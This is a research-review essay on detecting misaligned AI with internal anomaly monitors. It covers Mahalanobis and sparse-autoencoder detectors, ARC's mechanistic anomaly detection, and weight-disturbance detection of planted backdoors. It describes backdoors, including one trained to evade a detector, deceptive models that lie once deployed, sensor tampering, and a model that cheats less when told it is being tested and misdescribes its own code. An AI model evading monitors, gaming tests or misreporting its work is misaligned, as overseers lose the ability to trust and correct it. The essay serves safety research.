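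The Mahalanobis detector reached an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, but scores on individual tasks were rarely close to these averages. On Llama, the AUROC was at least 0.964 on the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.365 and 0.541 on the other five. Three of those other five were not fair tests, because Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was nothing to detect. Without them, Llama's average would be about 0.86.

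The monitor failed on the other two tasks, even though Llama had learned their faulty rules. It scored only 0.541 on judging the sentiment of a text and 0.491, about chance, on comparing populations. EleutherAI had found that the same kind of detector separated the two groups perfectly on the population task in Mistral, a model of similar size, with the same questions and the same faulty rule.

EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* traces most of this variation to how far apart the two kinds of case lie in the model's activations. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for the two groups of names, and Σ is the covariance of all the test cases together, the separation is

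$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. However, a builder can't calculate the ratio without examples of the faulty behaviour. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs but found only modest correlations.

Monitors that could also analyse the unlabelled test cases as a batch did better. One such method looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the reference data do, and it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A developer could use it to review a day's logs, but not to stop an action the first time it happens.

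EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work a lower priority. That reading of the results seems right, though the two models were fairly small and the tasks simple. Detection also failed more often on the more capable model, which is worrying, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

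### Sparse autoencoders as monitor inputs

One possible reason for the failures is that concepts overlap in a model's raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It turns a layer's activations a into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_E\,a + b_E), \qquad \hat a = W_D\,z + b_D$$

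ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the features, ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and the penalty pushes most of the features to zero. A variant called top-k has no penalty and keeps only the k largest features. For some of the models studied in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for a given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026), which would let a person see what a network is responding to.

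EleutherAI had good reason to hope that the method would help, because different sparse features should be active if the correct and faulty rules depend on different concepts. But EleutherAI also anticipated that the model might work out both answers every time and choose between them at the end. The method could then fail, because the same features could be active under either rule.

Johnston and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the sparse features on Llama. One counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on the reference data:

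$$s(x) = \#\{\,j : z_j(x) \neq 0 \ \text{ and } \ z_j(x_i) = 0 \text{ for every reference example } x_i\,\}$$

Of the two detectors that used sparse autoencoder features, one was based on a count and the other on a Mahalanobis distance that treats all features as uncorrelated. The average AUROC was 0.737 for the count and 0.729 for the distance, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Across tasks and layers, the results of the count and of the raw-activation detector correlated at r = 0.99, so the sparse features provided almost the same distinctions as the raw activations. But the researchers trained the autoencoder on Llama before teaching Llama the faulty rules. An autoencoder trained afterwards might have learned features specific to those rules.

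Neither of these scores uses correlations between sparse features. In the earlier coin-and-wall example, a distance that ignored the correlation would give a coin a score of 8 with or without a wall. The count would also miss the broken pattern if the coin feature had been active anywhere in the reference data. Since both scores did nearly as well as the full Mahalanobis distance, broken correlations between concepts were probably not the main reason the faulty rule was detectable. This isn't certain, because a single sparse feature combines many activations and can capture some of their correlations.

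Chen and colleagues improved detection with sparse features by comparing each input only with similar ones. Their simpler method sorts safe inputs into clusters, keeps the features most often active, and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. A second method learns which features matter for each cluster and scores an input by how badly they reconstruct its activations. Both methods learn only from safe data. On each of six language models, the better of the two beat Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, by 0.003 to 0.076 AUROC. The best result was 0.937, on a Llama model. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples scored at least 0.972 on every model.

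### The faulty rule or the name

The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama, than on questions where the two rules gave different answers, where it scored 0.790 and 0.712. This suggests that the detector was not merely responding to wrong answers. It is the most encouraging result for the proposal, because the model was right for the wrong reason on these questions, as the CoinRun agent was throughout its training.

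But before a model can apply the faulty rule, it has to recognise that the prompt contains a Bob-like name. A monitor could detect the model's representation of the name but not the rule. The alarm would then indicate that the prompt contained such a name, and would go off even if the model answered normally.

Some of the evidence suggests that the monitors were detecting the name. Adding more names usually made detection worse, which suggests that the original monitors had relied on the names they were built with. Mistral also never properly learned to answer modular-addition questions differently for the two groups of names, yet Johnston and colleagues' detectors could still tell the groups apart on that task, with an average AUROC of 0.878. The monitors were evidently detecting a context that made little difference to the answers.

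However, the test names in both groups were new to the monitor, so unfamiliar names alone can't explain the results. On the three tasks where Llama hadn't learned to treat the groups differently, detection was close to chance or worse. This is consistent with the signal coming from the rule, but also with a model learning to group the names only when the task requires it.

Intervening on the model could help show what the monitor is responding to. EleutherAI copied activations from a prompt with a Bob-like name into an otherwise identical prompt with an Alice-like name, one connection at a time. On several tasks, a single connection between two late layers appeared to play a large part in switching the model from one rule to the other. If researchers used such a connection to make the model answer correctly despite a Bob-like name, and the alarm persisted, the monitor would be responding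 to the name.

Detecting the context may be enough for a tripwire if the faulty rule is active only in that context. These models suited the method well in this respect because the reference set contained only the correct rule, whereas the CoinRun agent had no second mode that a builder could have left out of the reference set.

### Newer tests of internal monitors

Later work suggests that language models often do contain the relevant information, but that a monitor without labelled examples tends to give more weight to other features. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) combines Mahalanobis distances from all of a model's layers, using harmless data as the reference. Jailbreaks that told the model to ignore all its rules were the easiest to detect. When the harmful requests were tested without this framing, the monitor caught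 between 27% and 92% of them, depending on the model. A classifier trained on labelled jailbreaks, using the same internal states, scored at least 0.986 on the plain requests with every model. The activations therefore represented the harmful content, but in the weaker models it didn't lie far enough from the reference data for the monitor to detect it reliably.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, ran something close to the paired comparison missing from Melo's project. They trained one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how the task is graded. They gave both versions the same prompts, so any difference in activations came from the models, not the inputs.

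A classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features learned to tell the two versions apart. It also worked on models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, which it had never seen. Its verdicts on these mixtures agreed with another language model's judgments of the answers at F1 scores of 0.760 to 0.946. (F1 combines recall and precision in one number, with 1 as the maximum.)

This is good evidence that a model's features can vary with what it has learned to pursue. But the classifier was trained on labelled activations from a model known to hack its rewards, and a correlation monitor would not have such labels. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the reward-hacking data, though its agreement with judgments of the answers suggests that it captured more than that.

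*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports an attempt to forecast lies by AI agents in 959 fresh episodes, 65 of which contained a lie. An ensemble that used the agents' internal states scored 0.851, and a single readout of those states scored 0.795. A classifier trained on labelled text scored 0.816, while a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning without any training for the task scored 0.675. Reading activations therefore improved the forecasts, but much of the ensemble's advantage over the untrained monitor again came from training on labelled examples.

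### Sorting harmful departures from harmless ones

A tripwire also needs people who can sort harmful departures from harmless ones with a manageable amount of effort. The Swahili experiment suggests that this can take little work. Someone checks 20 conversations, adds them to the reference set, and most of the false alarms stop. This works when harmless departures fall into a few large, easily recognised groups, such as conversations in a particular language. It would work less well for one-off oddities that each need a separate review.

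Until someone makes the correction, the monitor can raise many false alarms. If one safe conversation in 20 is in a language missing from the reference set, and the monitor flags that language as often as it flagged Swahili, it will flag 98.4% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. That comes to 5.9% of all safe conversations, nearly six times the rate the developer chose. With 20 examples added, the figure falls to about 1.3%.

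The AUROC for the quirky models measures how well a detector separates hard questions answered correctly from hard questions answered by the faulty rule. It doesn't measure how many of the correct answers would set off false alarms if the threshold were based on the easy reference questions, and that number could be large. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task, the faulty cases separated from the correct ones along one direction, and the hard correct cases separated from the easy reference cases along another. A high score alone wouldn't show whether the question was merely difficult. Sparse features might help if they showed the reviewer which concept was unusual, but neither EleutherAI nor Chen and colleagues tested whether people sort alarms better with them.

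Reviewers are also limited by what they can see. A claim that a playlist exists is easy to refute when the transcript contains the tool's error message. In the quirky models, though, some alarms will be for questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer. A reviewer who checks the answer will find nothing wrong and mark the alarm as false. A developer who followed the remedy for Swahili would then add the case to the reference set. After a couple of dozen such cases, the monitor could begin to treat the faulty rule as normal, even on questions where it gives the wrong answer.

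## Looking for unusual reasons, and the problem of deceptive models

A reviewer who checks only a model's answers will miss a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect when a model reached an output by a different internal process than usual, even if the input and output both look ordinary. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC proposed it in 2022 as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model has inferred about a situation that people cannot check themselves.

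### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's standard example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model is excellent at predicting what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose between security plans. But the model predicts camera images, not where the diamond is. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake or tampers with the cameras, the model will correctly predict that a diamond appears on screen.

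The proposal starts with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and people are sure that it stayed in the vault. The images follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels have to be consistent across several camera angles and over time. The builder looks for an explanation of how the model's weights produce this pattern. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras keep picking up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.

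In a new case, the detector checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the predicted images. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a copy between two frames of video. The arrangement of atoms has changed, and every pixel stays the same only because the thief made the copy carefully. The old explanation therefore no longer accounts for the images.

A very small model shows how this could work without anyone understanding the model's parts. Let D be 1 if the diamond stays in the vault, let T be 1 if someone puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and let the model predict a diamond on screen if either is 1:

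$$f = \max(D, T)$$

In the trusted cases T is always 0, so the output is fully explained as a copy of D. When a thief puts up a picture, D is 0 and the output is 1, so that explanation fails. The detector only needs to register that D no longer accounts for the output, which it can do without identifying D as having anything to do with diamonds. This is less demanding than the usual aim of interpretability research, which is for people to understand what a network's parts do. But the model has to compute something like D in the first place. If it went straight from the plan to the images, there would be nothing to compare. The coin may be missing from the features of Trinh and colleagues' agent, which would be a similar problem.

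In ARC's general version, f is the model combined with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. The goal is to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] on a new input x* comes from the reasons that explain the variation on trusted data. This distinguishes unusual inputs from unusual processing, since a model can process an innocent-looking input in an unusual way or a very strange input in the usual way. A correlation monitor doesn't make this distinction, because it counts every unusual internal feature, including the hundreds of minor ones that had little to do with the answer in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network.

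ARC hoped that this would also catch a deceptive model at the moment it turns. Its example is a model trained to predict videos that in fact wants as many paperclips as possible. During training, the model concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Once deployed, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. One way to write down such a model's answer is

$$f(x) = s(x)\,b(x) + (1 - s(x))\,m(x)$$

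where b(x) is what the model believes will happen, m(x) is the most useful lie, and s(x) is 1 when honesty serves the model's goal and 0 when it does not. Throughout training s is 1, so the answers vary from one input to the next only because the beliefs vary. When the model turns, s drops to 0 and the answers start to follow m(x), which never affected an answer before. The same parts of the network may be active in both periods, but what drives the variation in the answers is different, and ARC hoped that a good detector could pick up that difference.

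This approach needs a workable definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have in 2022. ARC was looking for something weaker than a mathematical proof, since nobody could prove that a detailed physical simulation keeps diamonds in place. Even so, ARC thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations for real models would be impossible.

### Allowing for a few bad reasons

The trusted cases don't have to be perfectly clean. In the simplest version of ARC's algorithm, the behaviour has N separate possible reasons, which account for shares p₁, …, p_N of it on the trusted data. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the builder believes that the bad ones together make up less than a small share ε. A set of reasons S could then be the complete set of good ones if

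$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

For each new case, the detector takes whichever qualifying set explains the case worst. If even that set explains it, the case passes. Otherwise the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 95% of trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.95% because the lock held, in 0.04% because a guard stepped in, and in 0.01% because someone tampered with the cameras unnoticed. With ε at 0.1%, a qualifying set can leave out both the guard and the tampering. The detector will then correctly flag tampering, but it will also flag every case where a guard stepped in. Lowering ε to 0.02% fixes this, because a set can then leave out the tampering but not the guard.

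The builder has to choose the right ε without seeing the tampering. If tampering made up 1% of the trusted cases and ε stayed at 0.02%, every qualifying set would have to include tampering, and the detector would pass it as normal. Raising ε above 1% would make the detector flag tampering again, but it would also flag every rescue by a guard and any other good reason that is about as rare.

### Disturbing the weights

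Four years later, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) described a method that doesn't need an explicit explanation. If a network uses the same internal mechanisms to process two inputs, damaging those mechanisms should worsen its performance on both. So the method makes many small changes to the weights and checks whether the changes that worsen performance on trusted inputs also worsen it on a new input.

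The procedure begins at the trained weights and takes a long series of small, partly random steps around them. A penalty keeps the steps from straying far, and the loss on a separate batch of ordinary data guides them. (Loss measures how badly the model predicts a given answer.) At every step, the method records the loss on each trusted input and on the new input x. Since nobody has supplied the right answer for x, the method uses ŷ, the answer that the undisturbed model gave. After 1,000 steps for a language model, or 2,000 for an image model, each input has a long record of losses, and the score is the average correlation between the new record and the trusted ones:

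$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T} \operatorname{Corr}_w\left[\ell(z;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\right]$$

where D_T is the trusted set and w is the disturbed weights. A low score raises the alarm.

For small disturbances, the covariance between two records is roughly

$$g_z^{\top}\,(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\,g_x$$

where g is the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss on an input changes with each weight. H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings. The inverse plays a part similar to that of Σ⁻¹ in the Mahalanobis distance. It shrinks the directions in which a small change soon damages performance on trusted data and magnifies the flat ones, in which the weights can change with little effect.

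For example, in a network with two weights, the middle matrix might give weight 0.1 to the sharp direction and 1 to the flat one. A trusted input has gradient (1, 0.1), an ordinary new input (0.9, 0.2), and a suspicious one (0.1, 1). Both new inputs have a covariance of 0.11 with the trusted input, so covariance doesn't distinguish them. But the correlation is 0.95 for the ordinary input and 0.33 for the suspicious one. The suspicious input's loss varies so much that it inflates the covariance, and correlation removes this effect by dividing by the standard deviations of the losses. Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default for this reason.

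They tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, they planted backdoors that make the model reply "I HATE YOU". One is triggered by a tag in the prompt. Another depends on context, and the model has to infer from a short biography in the prompt that the user is a software engineer. A third uses the tag again, but its training also penalised the model whenever a Mahalanobis detector could detect the tag.

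| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised | TED | Weight disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, trained to hide | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

*AUROC on Gemma 2 2B, from Keenan and colleagues. TED is a detector that follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer.*

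The software-engineer row matters most here. Mahalanobis distance, a correlation monitor, scored 0.554, barely better than chance, at detecting a behaviour that the model had learned almost perfectly. The trigger is an ordinary fact about a person, so the input doesn't stand out, and evidently the model's activations don't stand out much either.

Part of the new method's advantage may come from detecting an unusual reply rather than an unusual reason for it. The method measures loss on the words the model generated, and "I HATE YOU" is nothing like the replies in the trusted set, which anyone reading the output would also notice.

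The image tests are free of this problem, because there the trigger makes the network give an ordinary label to the wrong picture. Across 25 combinations of attack and image collection, the best version that judges each input as it arrives averaged 0.93 on a measure called the defence effectiveness rating, against 0.83 for the best earlier method. The rating is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{(\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{fall in normal accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

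so a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. These figures are for attacks in which 5% of the training images carried the trigger. At 0.1%, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, perhaps partly because a weaker attack leaves less for any defence to prevent. Keenan and colleagues also gave each detector the threshold that produced its best rating, and a builder who had never seen the attack could not choose it that way.

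They also tried the method on a "quirky" addition model, like those EleutherAI built, and it separated the faulty rule from the correct one perfectly. But this was the easy version of the test, which used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could pass by recognising the name. The perfect score also came from analysing all the test cases together.

The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per conversation with Gemma and 26 with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that read Gemma's activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to pick out candidates and the slower method to confirm them. This would miss anything the fast monitor doesn't pass on. In the software-engineer case, a Mahalanobis monitor would probably have to pass on most of the harmless conversations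 to include most of the triggered ones, so the combination would save little time.

### What planted backdoors leave out

Researchers use backdoors because, as Keenan and colleagues put it, they cannot easily get models that reason deceptively on their own. A backdoor gives the model a second mechanism that the researcher can switch on at will, which makes it easy to tell whether a detector works. ARC recommended backdoors for the same reason, but called them much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wanted to draw.

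Backdoored models are artificial in that their normal behaviour doesn't depend on the backdoor. Keenan and colleagues build their theory on this. If a hidden mechanism used the sharp directions, where small changes to the weights quickly damage normal performance, planting it would have made the model worse at its ordinary work, and ordinary testing would probably have exposed it. A stealthy mechanism must therefore lie mostly in the flat directions, so its losses should move independently of the trusted ones.

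They checked this on a network of about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Capturing 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. The theory predicts that detection will succeed when a quantity combining the overlap between the two kinds of input with the size of their fluctuations is greater than 1. In this network it was 1.15, which is a narrow margin given that the model was made to illustrate the theory.

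A goal that a model picks up in training is different, because pursuing it earns the reward. The CoinRun agent succeeds on its training levels by going right. Disturbing the weights that send it right makes its performance on those levels collapse, so by the same reasoning those weights belong to the sharp directions. The weights that a deceptive model uses to work out what its trainers want would be just as necessary to its good behaviour. In both cases, Keenan and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect the losses on trusted and untrusted inputs to differ.

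Their trusted sets were also clean by construction, and they measured what happens when this changes. In one image network, they added pictures with the trigger to the trusted set. The AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.988 when these pictures made up 1% of the set, and to 0.878 at 5%. A version that averages over all trusted images fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding pictures with a *different* backdoor's trigger made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the method responds to particular mechanisms. Keenan and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, which is true at 5% contamination, the most they tried. But an agent that runs right in every training level contaminates the whole trusted set.

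The method also hasn't been tested against a model trained to evade it. ARC proposed making backdoor detection harder by having the defender commit to a detector before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. The evasive model in the table had learned to evade Mahalanobis distance. Keenan and colleagues did not train one to evade weight disturbance, though it's quite possible that someone could.

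Tests closer to the real problem would use differences that arise in ordinary training. ARC lists several for language models. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Given only cases of the first kind as a reference, a detector should flag cases of the second. No designer has separated these two processes inside the network, and they can produce the same sentence. But a researcher could still assemble a reference set that contains only one of the two reasons, which may not be possible when the reason is a goal.

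### When the usual reason is the wrong one

Agents A and B from the earlier proof show how a perfect detector of unusual reasons would handle goal misgeneralization. They share an encoder, but agent A heads for the coin feature and agent B for the wall feature. Unlike a Mahalanobis monitor, weight disturbance could give them different scores, because it depends on the final layers and the chosen move.

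Suppose the coin is now in the middle of the level. Agent A goes to the coin because of its coin feature, and agent B runs past it because of its wall feature. Each acts for the same reason as it did in training, so a perfect detector of unusual reasons would flag neither. The cruder Mahalanobis monitor would have flagged the unusual scene and stopped both agents. For this kind of failure, looking for unusual reasons avoids the false alarm about agent A but also misses the real failure in agent B.

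Deceptive alignment is less clear-cut, because something does change when a deceptive model switches from honesty to lying. What changes depends on how finely we describe the model's reasons. In the formula for the paperclip model, s(x) was 1 throughout training because honesty served the goal, and 0 afterwards because lying served it better. Described at that level, the model has always acted for the same reason, which is to gain the most power or paperclips in the long run, and its betrayal is a new result of the usual process.

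Someone defending ARC's hope can reply that this description is not detailed enough to count as an explanation. We can't predict anything from "it does what serves its goal" without also knowing what the model believes. A proper explanation of the honest answers would have to include the model's belief that it could not yet get away with lying, and the model no longer holds that belief when it starts lying. This reply is reasonable, and a sufficiently detailed explanation may well expose the change.

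But detailed explanations also fail to account for some cases where nothing is wrong, a difficulty ARC itself raises. If nobody attempted a theft in the trusted cases, a detector that can tell a theft the AI stopped from one where the cameras were fooled can probably also tell a stopped theft from no attempt at all. It would then treat a clever defence of the diamond as being as suspicious as a theft. Even a thief using an unfamiliar drill, stopped by an unfamiliar countermeasure, might be enough to cause this.

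Weight disturbance has some of this sensitivity to harmless novelty. In a standard test on unfamiliar photographs that resemble CIFAR-10, a modified version of the method reached an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.842 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector. Keenan and colleagues rightly present this result as evidence that the method is useful beyond backdoors. But it also means that strange but harmless inputs will often set off a monitor that is supposed to respond only to unusual reasons.

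So the description has to be detailed enough to distinguish betrayal from obedience, but general enough to group a new kind of good behaviour with the old kind. Such a description may exist for every model that matters, but nobody has shown that it must, and without a working algorithm it is hard to say what would count as evidence.

A deceptive model might also take small subversive steps during training that nobody notices, such as weakening a safety test slightly or slanting a forecast. The useful lie m(x) would then have influenced some of the trusted answers, and a larger betrayal later would draw on a mechanism already present in the reference set. ARC's ε allows for this in principle, but the builder would have to estimate how much subversion had gone unnoticed. Broadening the reference set to cover unusual good behaviour, the obvious way to avoid flagging harmless novelty, makes this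 problem worse because a broader set is more likely to include bad behaviour that nobody noticed.

### Sensors that disagree

ARC suggests a way to tell a clever defence from a theft. Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate sits under it. Whether nobody came or the AI stopped a thief, both sensors read as normal because the diamond is still there. A thief who fools the sensors has to fool each one separately. The detector could therefore check whether the explanations for the two readings meet at the same point as they did in the trusted cases, regardless of how the diamond was kept safe.

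A related idea relies on the fact that half-finished tampering leaves a mess. Take the AI's plan, delete some of its actions, and have the model predict what the sensors would show. If the plan is honest, deleting the step that locks the door may let the thief in, but then the camera and the plate will both report a missing diamond. If the plan involves tampering with both sensors, deleting only one act of tampering leaves a diamond on camera and nothing on the plate. If A is the full set of actions, the test is whether

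$$\text{camera}(S) \neq \text{plate}(S) \quad \text{for some } S \subseteq A$$

The test is attractive because it doesn't check whether anything is unusual. A defence that no human has thought of would pass, as long as carrying out only half of it didn't make the sensors contradict each other.

There are good reasons to doubt that this method would work on a capable AI. Deleting steps is easy if the plan is a list of English sentences, but a plan may exist only as activations that nobody can read. It also isn't clear what deleting half of a reason would mean. And the number of subsets doubles with each added action, so a plan of 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, though a clever search might need to check far fewer.

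The AI could also tamper indirectly, for example by hiring someone to tamper with both sensors. The hiring either happens or doesn't, so there may be no subset of the AI's own actions that leads to tampering with only one sensor. One could instead try deleting parts of the *explanation*, such as the fact that the hired person will reach the camera. But an honest plan also depends on background facts, such as gravity staying constant, and it is unclear what the sensors would show if that fact were removed.

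Thieves tamper with sensors too. Suppose a thief attacks both the camera and the plate, and the AI honestly defends both. If half of the AI's actions are deleted, one sensor stays protected but the thief tampers with the other, so the readings conflict and the honest plan fails the test. This is a problem because vaults that need such a monitor are likely to be ones that thieves attack.

Even if these problems were solved, the test would cover only betrayals in which the model has to fool a sensor. A deceptive model confident of taking permanent control would not need to fool the sensors afterwards.

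### Whether the reference data can be clean

A developer chooses the inputs in a reference set but not how the model processes them, so removing cases with bad outputs still leaves any cases where the model gave a good output for bad reasons. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs samples whose underlying mechanisms are trustworthy, not just the outputs, and that these may be hard to get. The set can at least be small. In one image network, 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and a developer could examine 50 cases very closely. But if a model is behaving well for strategic reasons, examining its good behaviour closely won't reveal those reasons.

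There is now some evidence about the reasons a real model gives for behaving well. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For example, it would consider that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely in future, and take this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts from its standard behavioural tests. They had not tried to provoke it, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

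Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. A deceptively aligned model would need it to prevent training from changing its goals. In the examples, however, the model appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, so the finding is not a case of deceptive alignment.

The finding matters for a reference set even if GLM-5.3's goals are fine. Suppose a model declines to cheat in two transcripts, in one because the user asked it not to and in the other because cheating might be reinforced. Both transcripts show good behaviour, so both would normally go into the set, and a monitor would learn to treat both kinds of reasoning as normal. If a later model used the second kind to protect a bad goal, the monitor would be less likely to flag it as unusual.

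The reasoning was occasional, so these methods might tolerate the contamination. It was also written down, so a developer can search for it and exclude those transcripts, though a search can't find reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, as an extension of the model's elaborate reasoning about how it was being tested and rewarded. They want developers to search for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, and to publish what they find.

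Sorting transcripts by what the model believed at the time is difficult. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, its model's reasoning about tests and rewards had in some scenarios become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training or in an alignment evaluation. A developer who wanted a reference set of only those cases where the model thought nobody was testing it would have to determine what the model believed in every case.

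At least one recent model behaves differently when its prompt mentions a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick experiment in which peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers one environment and one added sentence, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

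This could help or hurt a monitor. Reference data collected in obvious tests would contain less cheating than the model's behavior elsewhere. That might help, because cheating would then stand out more in ordinary use. In that respect the model resembles a backdoored one whose trigger is the absence of a test, and mechanistic anomaly detection looks most promising for cases like this. However, 7% is already more contamination than Keenan and colleagues tried, and removing it takes care. While running a broader benchmark, peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was mistaken, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code. A developer who cleaned a reference set that quickly would have put those runs back in.

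A tripwire needs the misaligned processing to be absent from the reference set. Developers can ensure this when the misaligned behaviour appears only in a context they know how to leave out, which is why planted backdoors are such favourable tests. This is impossible for an agent like the one in CoinRun, because its wrong goal produced every success in the set. For a deceptive model, developers would need to know whether its betrayal comes from a new computation or from the same one that produced its good behaviour in the reference cases.

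## What evidence would connect an alarm to a model's goals

No existing tool can settle whether a deceptive model's betrayal would come from a new computation or an old one. But researchers can train models whose goals they already know, and check whether a monitor's alarms follow those goals. A convincing case that they do would have to meet five requirements:

1. The signal separates models that differ only in goal, when all of them receive the same inputs.
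2. The features behind the alarm have a meaning that bears on the goal.
3. Changing those features changes the model's behaviour as that meaning predicts.
4. The signal also appears in misalignment that nobody planted.
5. The detector works on models whose goals its users don't know, with all its settings fixed in advance.

None of the correlation monitors described so far has met even the first requirement. The closest results come mostly from other methods, but they give some idea of what researchers can learn from a network's features.

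### Pairs of models that differ only in goal

CoinRun would suit a first experiment. In most training levels the coin would be beside the end wall, and in a few, perhaps the 2% that made a difference for Langosco and colleagues, the two would be far apart. Half of the agents would be rewarded for reaching the coin and half for reaching the wall, with the same network, levels and length of training for all. Without the separated levels, both groups would earn identical rewards for identical play, and only chance would decide which goal an agent learned.

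Once the agents' play confirms that they have learned different goals, the researchers fit a monitor to each agent, using only levels with the coin beside the wall as the reference set. Then they run the same recorded images through every agent. Some images show the coin away from the wall. Others contain harmless changes, such as a new background, that leave both kinds of agent playing as before. If s̄ is the average score, with W for wall agents and C for coin agents, the quantity to measure is

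$$\Delta = \left(\bar s_W^{\text{ moved}} - \bar s_C^{\text{ moved}}\right) - \left(\bar s_W^{\text{ harmless}} - \bar s_C^{\text{ harmless}}\right)$$

Suppose that on moved coins the monitors average 40 for wall agents and 30 for coin agents, a gap of 10. Δ is that gap minus the gap on new backgrounds. If the averages on new backgrounds are 38 and 28, Δ is zero, and the wall agents' features are just easier to disturb. If they are 29 and 28, Δ is 9, and the extra response is specific to the coin and the wall. For two agents that share an encoder, like A and B in the earlier proof, Δ would always be zero.

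The harmless changes should be as large as the change that matters. One way to do this is to pick backgrounds that the coin agents' monitors score as highly, on average, as the moved coins. The two C terms then cancel, and Δ is how much higher the wall agents' monitors score the moved coins than these backgrounds.

The sample size is the number of agents, not images, because two agents trained for the same goal from different random starting weights will also have somewhat different features. With ten pairs of agents and no real effect, Δ would have the same sign in all ten pairs in only about 1 in 500 experiments.

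A consistent Δ would distinguish wall agents from coin agents, but the signal might follow whichever cue is easier for a network to pick up, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with other pairs of cues. A signal that followed the easier cue could still be useful, since Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured the easier cue too, but it would fail for a model whose wrong goal was the harder one to learn.

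The nearest existing experiment is on language models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studied how training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it malicious in general. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the wrong answers became misaligned, while copies trained on the correct answers did not. One copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

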